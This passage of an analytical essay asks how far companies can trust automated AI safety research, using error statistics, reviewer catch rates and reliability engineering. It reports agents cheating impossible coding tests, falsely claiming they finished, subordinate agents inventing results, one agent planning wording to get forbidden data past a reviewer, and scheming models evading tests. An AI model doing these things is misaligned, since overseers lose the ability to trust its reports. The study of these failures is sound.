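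Chen and colleagues chose this work because it is easy to measure, with public benchmarks already available for the ten failures to show whether a method works. They contrast it with the tasks that worry Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, where flawed human judgment would let an agent's errors through. Even the most ambitious experiment by Chen and colleagues depended on a measured score. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and got it to 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full training. An eleventh failure that nobody had thought to measure would not have affected the score, so the experiment seems close to a test of AI systems aligning their successors but not a complete one.

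### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no numerical score to aim for. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

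The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The experts rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A second test of one question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, showed nearly all the same weaknesses.

Reviewers also reject papers for being dull or badly written, so a rejected paper isn't necessarily false. But the experts did find conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. One question was how to detect when the data given to a model differ from the data it was built for. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and wrote a paper arguing that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap". The failure of a few signals does not show that all the others would fail. If a company had accepted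 the paper unread, it might have abandoned a line of research that could still work.

The agents were fairly honest about what they had done. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant attempt to misrepresent the experiments. The agents began with exciting claims and dropped them when the data didn't support them. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misreported results. The agent in charge, which Kirgis and colleagues had told to double-check its subordinates' work, caught the problem each time. The count leaves out any errors that both this agent and the people reading the logs missed, so the true catch rate could be lower.

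The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The researchers plan to repeat the test with stronger models. Still, both graders were confident in their verdicts, and they objected to basic choices of data and reasoning rather than matters of taste.

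The contrast with Anthropic's study matters for Result B, the deception probe. An agent can improve the probe's score on a good set of known deceptive answers, much as Chen and colleagues' agents improved theirs. Judging whether that score shows that the probe will work on a new model is an open-ended task. An agent's record on the first task is poor evidence of how well it does the second, even if both results appear in the same document.

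### Mathematics with and without machine-checked proofs

Mathematics offers a clearer standard of correctness. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model produced most of the manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

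OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery of the error to an internal OpenAI audit, while the later Infobae article credits outside experts. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes that ranged from repaired proofs to an updated citation. Infobae reports that some of these manuscripts had faults that invalidated their conclusions.

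Withdrawn manuscripts make up 0.4% of the collection, and withdrawn and revised manuscripts together make up 2.4%. Mathematicians have read only a small part of the collection, so neither figure is an error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven of them relevant and found only one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

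The press accounts don't say how many of the 17 corrected or withdrawn manuscripts had Lean proofs, so readers can't use them to compare the error rates of manuscripts with and without such proofs. The reason to trust the formalised results is that Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules, however persuasive the prose is. Scientific American wrote of an earlier OpenAI result that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". If so, the formalised part of the collection may be the best current example of research that people can safely accept without reading the argument.

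Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what the manuscript claims and that its assumptions are reasonable. Lean also doesn't test whether a result is new or important. Scientific American describes a result from OpenAI's Astra model that mathematicians found less original than it first seemed, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

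OpenAI's model produced a Lean proof of every argument in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In October, the company published far more results and did not formalise many of them. A representative said about half had appeared without full verification. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, many more than the collection covers, and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The company may have discarded many false proofs before publishing. If so, a low error rate among the published results would partly reflect OpenAI's screening, and a user without that screening should expect more errors. Sutherland wants OpenAI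 to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

### Everyday work and false reports of success

Most research at an AI company consists of ordinary tasks rather than theorems or conference papers. OpenAI reported in September that agents' success rates on such tasks had generally risen between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. An intervention doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake, since a researcher may also step in to clarify what she wants. Still, the success rate measures agents working with people, and agents working alone would presumably do worse.

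OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those whose outcome the classifier could not determine. This is a reasonable way to measure success, but it excludes the tasks where undetected errors are most likely, because nobody can easily tell what happened in them. The figures are therefore more useful for Result A, the data loader, than for Result C, the claim that the next model is not scheming.

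An agent that can't do a task may pretend to have succeeded instead of saying so. Developers test for this with tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, and they publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Bowkis and colleagues cite system card results showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Both figures date from spring 2026, and the companies have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

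Most ordinary tasks are possible, so the rates of 29% and 45% for impossible tasks are not the share of an agent's ordinary work that is fraudulent. That share also depends on how difficult the work is. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and can do 80 of them. If it falsely claims success on 29% of the other 20, it hands in about 86 results as finished, and about 7% of them are false. If the tasks were harder and it could do only 40, the same rate of false claims would make about 30% of its finished results false. For a data loader like Result A, 7% is below the 11% threshold for skipping a check, and 30% is far above it.

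This calculation assumes that agents respond to tasks that are too hard for them as they do to impossible ones, which may not be true. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study reported that they had failed at their original goals, but they could still complete their assignment by writing up a negative result. An agent that has to make a broken test pass has no honest way to finish. A laboratory could probably lower its rate of false reports by accepting "I could not do this" as finished work, though none of these studies tested that.

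### Are AI errors harder to spot?

Human researchers also make mistakes, so an error rate alone doesn't show that AI research needs closer checking. Bowkis and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute argue that errors in automated safety research will be harder to find than human ones, even if no agent is scheming. They give five reasons: optimisation pressure, mistakes unlike those people make, correlated research, the volume of research, and arguments that people can't follow. The evidence is strongest for volume and correlation, with some for optimisation pressure. The claims about unfamiliar mistakes and hard-to-follow arguments rest mainly on examples and predictions.

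Optimisation pressure comes from training agents to produce work that human judges approve of. If the judges consistently overlook some kind of error, training doesn't discourage it and may reward it, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Jiaxin Wen and co-authors found a similar effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Training on human approval made a model better at convincing people with limited time that its answers were right, but not better at the tasks. Those tasks were reading comprehension and short programs, so the size of the effect on research is unknown. The cheating in Chen and colleagues' study may be a similar case. One agent planned to vary its wording so it could defend forbidden training data to the reviewer as a general pattern.

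Bowkis and colleagues use "alien mistakes" to mean errors that a person would be unlikely to make and that reviewers therefore don't look for. Their example is an agent that tests a model for scheming with a file named "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model. A reviewer who concentrated on the statistics might never look at the file name. Agents do make strange choices. David Africa, who graded one of the papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". But he noticed the strangeness, and an odd mistake can be easier to see than a familiar one. Nobody seems to have shown that strange errors are harder to catch on average.

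The evidence for correlation is more direct. Agents that share a model, training data and reading tend to make the same choices. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy relied on the same basic technique, and 95% of those for reducing power seeking used the same family of training methods. A flaw in a common technique could therefore affect nearly all the results at once. OpenAI's sign error affected three manuscripts because two depended on the third. Human researchers also follow fashions and build on one another's mistakes, but they usually differ more from one another than agents running on the same model do. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the effect on an overall safety assessment, where a company may count ten papers as independent evidence when they all rest on one assumption.

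More automated work means more errors in total and less time to look for each one. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using about three agent-workdays for every human workday. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. The reviewers He and colleagues studied approved more code with less comment as their load grew. Mathematicians complained that even the list of abstracts for OpenAI's manuscripts, about 40 pages long, was overwhelming. Bowkis and colleagues add that a larger body of evidence can hide more connections between its parts.

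The last reason is that future methods for aligning systems far more capable than people may depend on concepts that people can't grasp, according to Bowkis and colleagues. No current result clearly fits that description, although some are already hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper that solved one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. The difficulty looks more like bad writing than superhuman insight, but either would prevent a reader from finding mistakes in the argument.

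Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. To test directly their claim that AI research is harder to check, researchers could give the same reviewers flawed work by people and by agents, matched for difficulty, and compare how many flaws they find in each. Without that comparison, the five reasons support caution about AI research more than they support any particular estimate of how much harder it is to check.

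### How many errors do reviewers catch?

To estimate how many errors automated researchers make, we need to know both how many errors reviewers find and what share of errors they catch. Four errors found in 100 results would imply about five actual errors if reviewers catch 80% of them, and about 20 if they catch 20%.

Ordinary peer review shows how inconsistent human checking can be. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half the accepted papers. Many of those disagreements were probably about importance rather than correctness. The conference also tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line, so peer-reviewed papers have been checked for errors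 less thoroughly than an outsider might suppose.

In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents could request reviews from another AI system that saw only the finished paper. Kirgis and colleagues list eight main criticisms by the human experts and pair each with a similar comment from that system's final reviews. For example, one review objected that six failed statistics do not show that nothing works, as Nguyen did. But the reviews buried the serious faults among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. An external AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its praise too much weight.

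The list shows where the experts and the AI reviewer agreed, and Kirgis and colleagues say only that the reviews raised many of the same issues, so these results don't establish a catch rate of eight out of eight. More importantly, both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts, so the study doesn't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised good work. A company using such a reviewer to decide which results people should check would need to know both its catch rate and its rate of false alarms.

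Another way to estimate a catch rate is to plant errors and see who finds them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, but the teams knew there was something to find, and they were investigating a model rather than reading a research report. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), an expert human stood in for a misaligned research agent, and auditors had difficulty catching the sabotage.

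Deliberate sabotage is probably harder to find than an honest mistake. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposed test that is closer to the case of ordinary errors. It would give AI safety researchers faulty outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them about the faults, to see whether they noticed. If they missed fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to catch subtle ones. The proposal's author now thinks the plan "mostly doesn't work in its current form", for "various reasons" that the post doesn't explain, but that a similar approach might work.

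Planting errors to measure how often researchers catch them has some foreseeable problems. Researchers who suspect a test will read more carefully than usual, which would make the catch rate look too high. The person planting the errors will tend to invent ones that people can imagine, and those are the wrong errors to test if Bowkis and colleagues are right about alien mistakes. Qualified participants are also scarce. Bowkis and colleagues propose a variant in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team searches for them with AI help. That would cover a wider range of errors, but the agent would still be making them on request.

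OpenAI's manuscripts could be used to measure how often experts catch errors that nobody planted. Mathematicians would read a sample of the unformalised proofs and record which ones they believe. OpenAI or anyone else could then try to formalise the same proofs in Lean, which may expose some false steps. The catch rate would be the share of those false steps that the mathematicians had already found. It would apply only to expert readers of AI-written mathematics. Reviewers of safety research, who have no equivalent of Lean to check their judgments afterwards, could do much worse.

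## Can a very low error rate be demonstrated?

Even with a perfect check, a company would have to examine a great many results to show that an agent rarely makes mistakes. If the agent's error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checked results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. So after *n* results without an error, the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

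Short records therefore show little. The ten successes in Chen and colleagues' study, for example, can't rule out an error rate of 25%.

The table applies the rule to the three example results, using the earlier thresholds for accepting a result unchecked.

| | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unchecked up to | 11% | 0.17% | 3 in a million |
| Error-free results needed, with a perfect check | 27 | 1,800 | 900,000 |
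| Error-free results needed, with the real check | 30 | 3,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Cost of that checking, in researcher-days | 30 | 60,000 | 3 billion |

The real checks need more results because they miss some errors. The check for C catches only 30% of errors, so most would not appear in the record.

In each case, the checking costs three times as much as a single error. With a catch rate of *d*, *n* clean results show only that the error rate is below about 3/(*dn*). This bound equals the threshold, *c*/(*dL*), when *n* = 3*L*/*c*. At a cost of *c* per check, the total is 3*L*.

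This is worthwhile for Result A. The company spends 30 researcher-days checking, then saves up to one researcher-day on each data loader it accepts unread. For Result C, it would have to accept at least three million further safety assessments unread to save as much time as it spent checking the first three million. It would do all the checking it had hoped to avoid, and nobody will ever produce that many assessments.

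An agent also has to be much better than the threshold to have a fair chance of passing. An agent whose true error rate is at the threshold has only a 5% chance of getting through a run this long without an error, compared with 74% for one whose error rate is ten times lower.

The rule also assumes that the checked results are typical of those the company will accept. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, where there are roughly three dogs for every four cats, the program would be right 90.7% of the time. Either tester could have calculated this by weighting the results by the proportions of cats and dogs in Germany. For Result C, nobody knows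 the right weights, because the assessments that matter most concern models that don't exist yet.

### How far should a clean record change one's mind?

A company may have some idea of how risky a process is before it looks at the record. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean record should change that view. She studies red-team evaluation, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful outputs.

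Kaur compares two hypotheses. On one, the model produces harmful outputs at an elevated rate *p*₁, and on the other, it does so at an acceptable rate *p*₀, which she usually sets at half of *p*₁. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is the chance of seeing it from the riskier model divided by the chance of seeing it from the safer one:

[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

The new odds that the model is the riskier kind are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. If testers try 520 prompts, the number in the widely used test set AdvBench, and the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds should now think there is about a 44% chance that the model is the riskier kind, so she has learned very little from the clean record.

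How small the ratio must be depends on the stakes. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. (This *L* is a ratio, unlike the loss *L* in the earlier formulas.) If *O*₀ is the prior odds that the model is unsafe, releasing it is justified when the likelihood ratio is no higher than

τ = 1/(*LO*₀).

If an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. A clean record must then contain 915 tests when the elevated harm rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 when it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

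The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm but only with the logarithm of the stakes. If an unsafe release were 10,000 times as bad as a delay, instead of 100 times, the company would need only twice as many tests. But a company with more to lose usually also has to worry about rarer harms, and ruling those out takes many more tests.

Kaur thinks critics underrate clean records for common harms. If the riskier kind of model produces harmful outputs at a rate of 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts cuts the odds that the tested model is of that kind by a factor of about 14. Even a run with one harmful output lowers those odds, because the riskier kind would produce about five. If the riskier kind's rate is 1 in 1,000, one harmful output in 520 prompts raises the odds by about half, which is stronger evidence than a clean run would be. If the rate is below about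 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean tests can't halve the odds. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such rare harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

Applying Kaur's method to research results extends it beyond what she discusses. Checked results replace test prompts, and false results replace harmful outputs. The mathematics is the same, but checking takes much more work. At 20 researcher-days per check, examining 9,204 deception probes would take about 184,000 researcher-days, nine times the loss from one bad probe.

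Research results are also seldom independent. Test prompts have the same problem, since people often write them in families from a shared template. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the average number of tests in a family and ρ is the correlation between them. With 25 tests per family and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand tests count for about 290. She treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly where it matters. For research agents, the correction could be drastic. If 150 training methods all use one technique and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, they are worth about two independent methods.

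A company also has to decide what counts as one test. Kaur describes an evaluation of Claude 2 in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged harmful. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users, from the report. A laboratory that claims an error rate of 1% for its agents should similarly explain whether that means 1% of papers, experiments or individual claims.

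### Better tests instead of more tests

A test that better distinguishes good from bad can replace thousands of weak ones. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a particular model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.1/0.9). Kaur calculates that about 4,400 clean prompts would provide as much evidence when the elevated harm rate is 1 in 1,000. If three independent campaigns of this kind all failed, the odds would fall by a factor of 729, more than enough for a τ of 0.01.

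How much evidence a failed campaign provides depends on the gap between its success rates against unsafe and safe models. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of both provides no evidence when it fails. If the rates are 90% for unsafe models and 85% for safe ones, five failed campaigns can provide less evidence than one failure of a campaign with a much wider gap. Kaur made up these rates as an illustration, and developers hardly ever report the real ones. To estimate them, testers would have to run the campaign on models known to be dangerous and on models known to be safe. For research results, tests with planted errors could provide both rates if they also included sound papers.

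This method appears to bring even Result C within reach, but only if the campaigns are independent. If the company starts with a 1% chance that the next model is scheming, four independent failed campaigns would reduce it to about 1 in 650,000, which is below 3 in a million. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a scheming model could evade every campaign of this type, perhaps because it recognises tests and behaves well in them. The chance of scheming after four failures is then about 1 in 6,400, a hundred times higher. Further failures of the same type would not reduce it, because a scheming model that had evaded four campaigns could almost certainly evade them all.

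Kaur warns that if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the success rate measured on other models is too optimistic. She also counts a campaign as one test, however many prompts it contains, because an expert who adapts each prompt to the last reply isn't running independent tests.

### Lessons from safety-critical software

Engineers faced the same difficulty when computers took over the controls of aircraft, where the target was about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that if a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior opinion about it should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. The observer would therefore have to see a program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before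 giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

They applied similar reasoning to the process that produces the software. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, and every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next attempt still has a one in twelve chance of failing. For research agents, bringing the chance of an error in the next result down to 3 in a million would take about 300,000 correct results. The rule of three requires more, 900,000, because it gives a bound that holds with 95% confidence, whereas this formula averages over the possible error rates.

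Finding and fixing errors helps less and less as a system improves. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, and the rest may take a very long time to appear. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

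A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired system. A research agent's track record likewise loses much of its value when the company changes the underlying model.

A combination of several moderately reliable programs can be shown to be very reliable if the programs fail independently. In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined systems in which separate teams write three programs and the majority answer wins. If each program independently gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, two or more will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli could say only that the chance of a failure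 in any given hour is between zero and about 1%.

Experiments have found that such programs don't fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each program has a 50% chance of getting the hardest 1% of inputs wrong and handles the rest correctly. Each program is then wrong on 0.5% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would be wrong on 0.0025% of inputs, but here both are wrong on 0.25%, a hundred times as many. Similarly, an AI reviewer is most likely to miss errors in the kind of work that the agent it is checking also tends to get wrong.

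A long trial may not reveal that programs' failures are correlated. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for a hundred years without seeing a joint failure. If they concluded that the programs failed independently, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

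Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can establish extreme reliability for a system that is rarely used and can be tested very quickly. Safety assessments are rare, but they can't be tested quickly, because testers also have to find out whether each answer was right. If a computer can check the answers, as Lean does for formal proofs, testing a million results is conceivable. But the company could then have the computer check each new result too.

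Levy and Perl (2026) are more optimistic about statistical testing. In *Bounding the Black Box*, they propose certifying neural networks, such as those that control a car's emergency brakes, to a failure rate of one in a billion. Their method makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's confidence in its most favoured wrong answer each time. It then fits a bell curve to those scores to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer.

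The curve lets testers estimate the rate of failures they have never seen, but the estimate is right only if the scores still follow the curve at its far end. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails when the scores don't fit a bell curve, as often happened with language models given text with typing errors. They report that the method's estimates came within 1% of exact counts on small networks, which is good accuracy for common failures but doesn't test the method on one-in-a-billion failures. They also use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error from sampling only some inputs. Getting that error down to one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ inputs. The proposal may be useful for more modest targets, but it doesn't overcome the limit that the older papers describe.

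### Starting with some confidence

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a claim of very high reliability has to rest mainly on what people had good reason to believe before testing. Someone who tests a program for only a thousand hours can't justify claiming an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failing unless she practically believed that before the test.

That makes the choice of starting beliefs very important. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible error rate, and hardly anyone has beliefs that detailed. An engineer may choose a probability curve because it makes the calculation easy, without noticing that it makes the conclusion too optimistic. Peter Bishop, Littlewood and co-authors developed a more cautious approach in "Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems" (2011). The engineer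 states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method calculates the worst conclusion compatible with them.

Suppose the company has good reason to be 90% confident that its agents' error rate is at most one in a million, but can't say how high the rate might be otherwise. Before any testing, the worst case is that agents that miss the target are always wrong, so the next result has about a 10% chance of being wrong. A thousand correct results would rule that out. The worst remaining case is that agents that miss the target err about once in a thousand results, since much worse agents would probably have been caught. The chance that the next result is wrong is then at most about 1 in 25,000, and after about 17,000 correct results it is at most 3 in a million.

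Seventeen thousand safety assessments are far fewer than the 300,000 results needed without any starting beliefs, but still too many to obtain. The reduction comes entirely from the initial 90% confidence, which itself needs to be justified. The engineer might be able to justify it if she understood how the agents worked or if a computer had verified part of their reasoning. If she were confident only because the agents had seemed reliable so far, she would be counting their track record twice.

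### The argument may be flawed

A company could try to avoid all this testing by arguing from theory that the risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such an argument can't justify an extremely low probability by itself. They were interested in risks such as the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The reader also has to consider the chance that the argument is wrong:

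P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in 100,000, or 10⁻⁵, to the overall risk, which is about ten thousand times the reported 10⁻⁹. Lowering the report's own estimate further would barely change the overall risk.

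When a report gives a risk of one in a billion, doubt about its argument is mostly a reason to think the risk is higher, because almost any other answer would be higher. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, such doubt might just as well mean that the risk is lower than reported.

The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know lives depend on the calculation.

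The same problem limits what agents can show about Result C. Suppose they estimate the chance of scheming at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that their argument is flawed. If it is, the company is left with its estimate without the argument, say 1%. The overall probability of scheming is then about 1 in 10,000, which is roughly the highest the company could accept if no check were available. To get that probability below 3 in a million, the company would have to be about 99.98% sure that the argument was sound.

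Ord and colleagues write that an argument can fail because its background theory is wrong, its model doesn't fit the case, or its calculations contain a mistake. Checking for one kind of failure may not help with the others. For Result C, the theory might be that scheming leaves traces in an AI system's activations. The model might be a set of smaller systems that researchers trained to scheme, and the calculations would include the code that measures how well a probe detects them. A second agent that reruns the code can find mistakes in the calculations, but it won't discover whether the smaller systems scheme differently from the new one.

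A second argument helps if it is independent of the first, meaning that the two don't fail for the same reason. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In the example of the one-in-a-billion report, a second independent argument would reduce the overall risk from about 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁸. Finding independent arguments is the best hope for justifying a very low probability.

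### Ten papers and one assumption

An overall safety assessment would draw on many arguments, but agents cannot always justify more confidence in it by writing more papers, because the papers may share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which ten papers rest on one assumption, and the overall assessment could be badly wrong even if no individual paper contains a mistake. They give no figures, but a simple calculation shows how much the shared assumption could matter.

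Suppose each paper favours safety by 3 to 1, meaning that it is certain to support safety if the model is safe and has a one in three chance of doing so if the model is scheming. If the ten papers are independent, together they favour safety by 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1.

Now suppose that the papers share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, all ten would favour safety whether or not the model is scheming. If the model is scheming, all ten could favour safety either because the assumption is true and every paper is wrong by chance, which has a probability of 0.9/59,049, or because the assumption is false, which has a probability of 0.1. The total is almost exactly 10%, so the papers together favour safety by only about 10 to 1.

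| Papers favouring safety | Strength if independent | Strength with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Someone who started with even odds of scheming would put the chance at 1 in 59,050 if the papers were independent, and at 1 in 11 if they shared the assumption. In the second case, the last five papers add almost nothing, and a thousand more wouldn't help. Research that reduced the chance of a false assumption from 10% to 1% would raise the odds against scheming to about 100 to 1. A company should direct its agents to test the assumption instead of writing more papers that rely on it.

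That advice works only if somebody has noticed the assumption. Some links are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique to study a model's activations. Others come from the agents' shared training, or from biases common to the people who review the work. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. The links can also change suddenly. Several papers might safely rely on the assumption that a model can't manipulate its own training, but once a more capable model learns to do so, the assumption fails in all of them at the same time.

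Basing the assessment on a few key papers would make the links easier to trace, but if an agent chooses the papers, the company has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies instead. The company would judge these by how well a second agent could use them to predict the original papers' conclusions, and people could then read them closely. But a mistake shared by the original papers could survive, because the test doesn't check whether their conclusions are true.

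Engineers sometimes draw diagrams called Bayesian belief networks, which record how each conclusion depends on others and on shared assumptions. These make the calculation above possible for larger collections, but only for the links in the diagram. To allow for missing links, the company can at least limit how much the papers count as evidence. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that all its papers share an unnoticed flaw that would make them favour safety regardless of the truth, it shouldn't let the whole collection count for more than 20 to 1 in favour of safety.

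## Does a claim that a powerful AI is safe need more than good average accuracy?

A company that limits how much its papers count as evidence may never get its estimate of the chance of scheming below 3 in a million. It might ask why it needs a lower estimate if its agents have an excellent overall record. For most purposes, people only require a research process to have good average accuracy.

The alternative is a tail guarantee, a justified bound on rare, severe errors. The term could mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may not support another.

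### Four kinds of tail guarantee

A single-claim bound is an upper limit on the probability that one particular claim is false. An executive who says the chance of the next model scheming is below 3 in a million is stating such a bound on Result C.

A series bound limits the chance of any disastrous error in a whole series of results. If each of *N* results has a probability *p* of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

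1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose the company relies on 1,000 decisive results, where a single error could be disastrous, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 9.5%. Lowering that to 1% would require an error probability of about 1 in 100,000 for each result. If errors tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower, but the damage is worse. In the extreme case, a single flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making all 1,000 results wrong.

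An every-input bound rules out some behaviour whatever input a system receives. For Result A, the bound might be that the new data loader returns the same examples as the old one for every valid file, so nobody has to know which files will turn up. Such a bound matters most when someone is choosing inputs to make the system fail. A system that fails on one input in a billion will rarely fail by chance, but an attacker who has found that input can use it deliberately.

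The last kind is a limit on the expected loss in the worst cases. Bankers use a version of this called expected shortfall, which is the average loss over, say, the worst 1% of outcomes. Suppose one research process loses 10 researcher-days in each of 10,000 cases, while another loses nothing in 9,990 cases and 10,000 researcher-days in each of the other ten. Both lose 10 researcher-days on average, but over the worst 100 cases the first loses an average of 10 and the second loses an average of 1,000.

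The release decision requires a single-claim bound on Result C. A company that expects to make many such decisions also needs a series bound, especially if each decision depends on the previous one.

### A chain of AI generations

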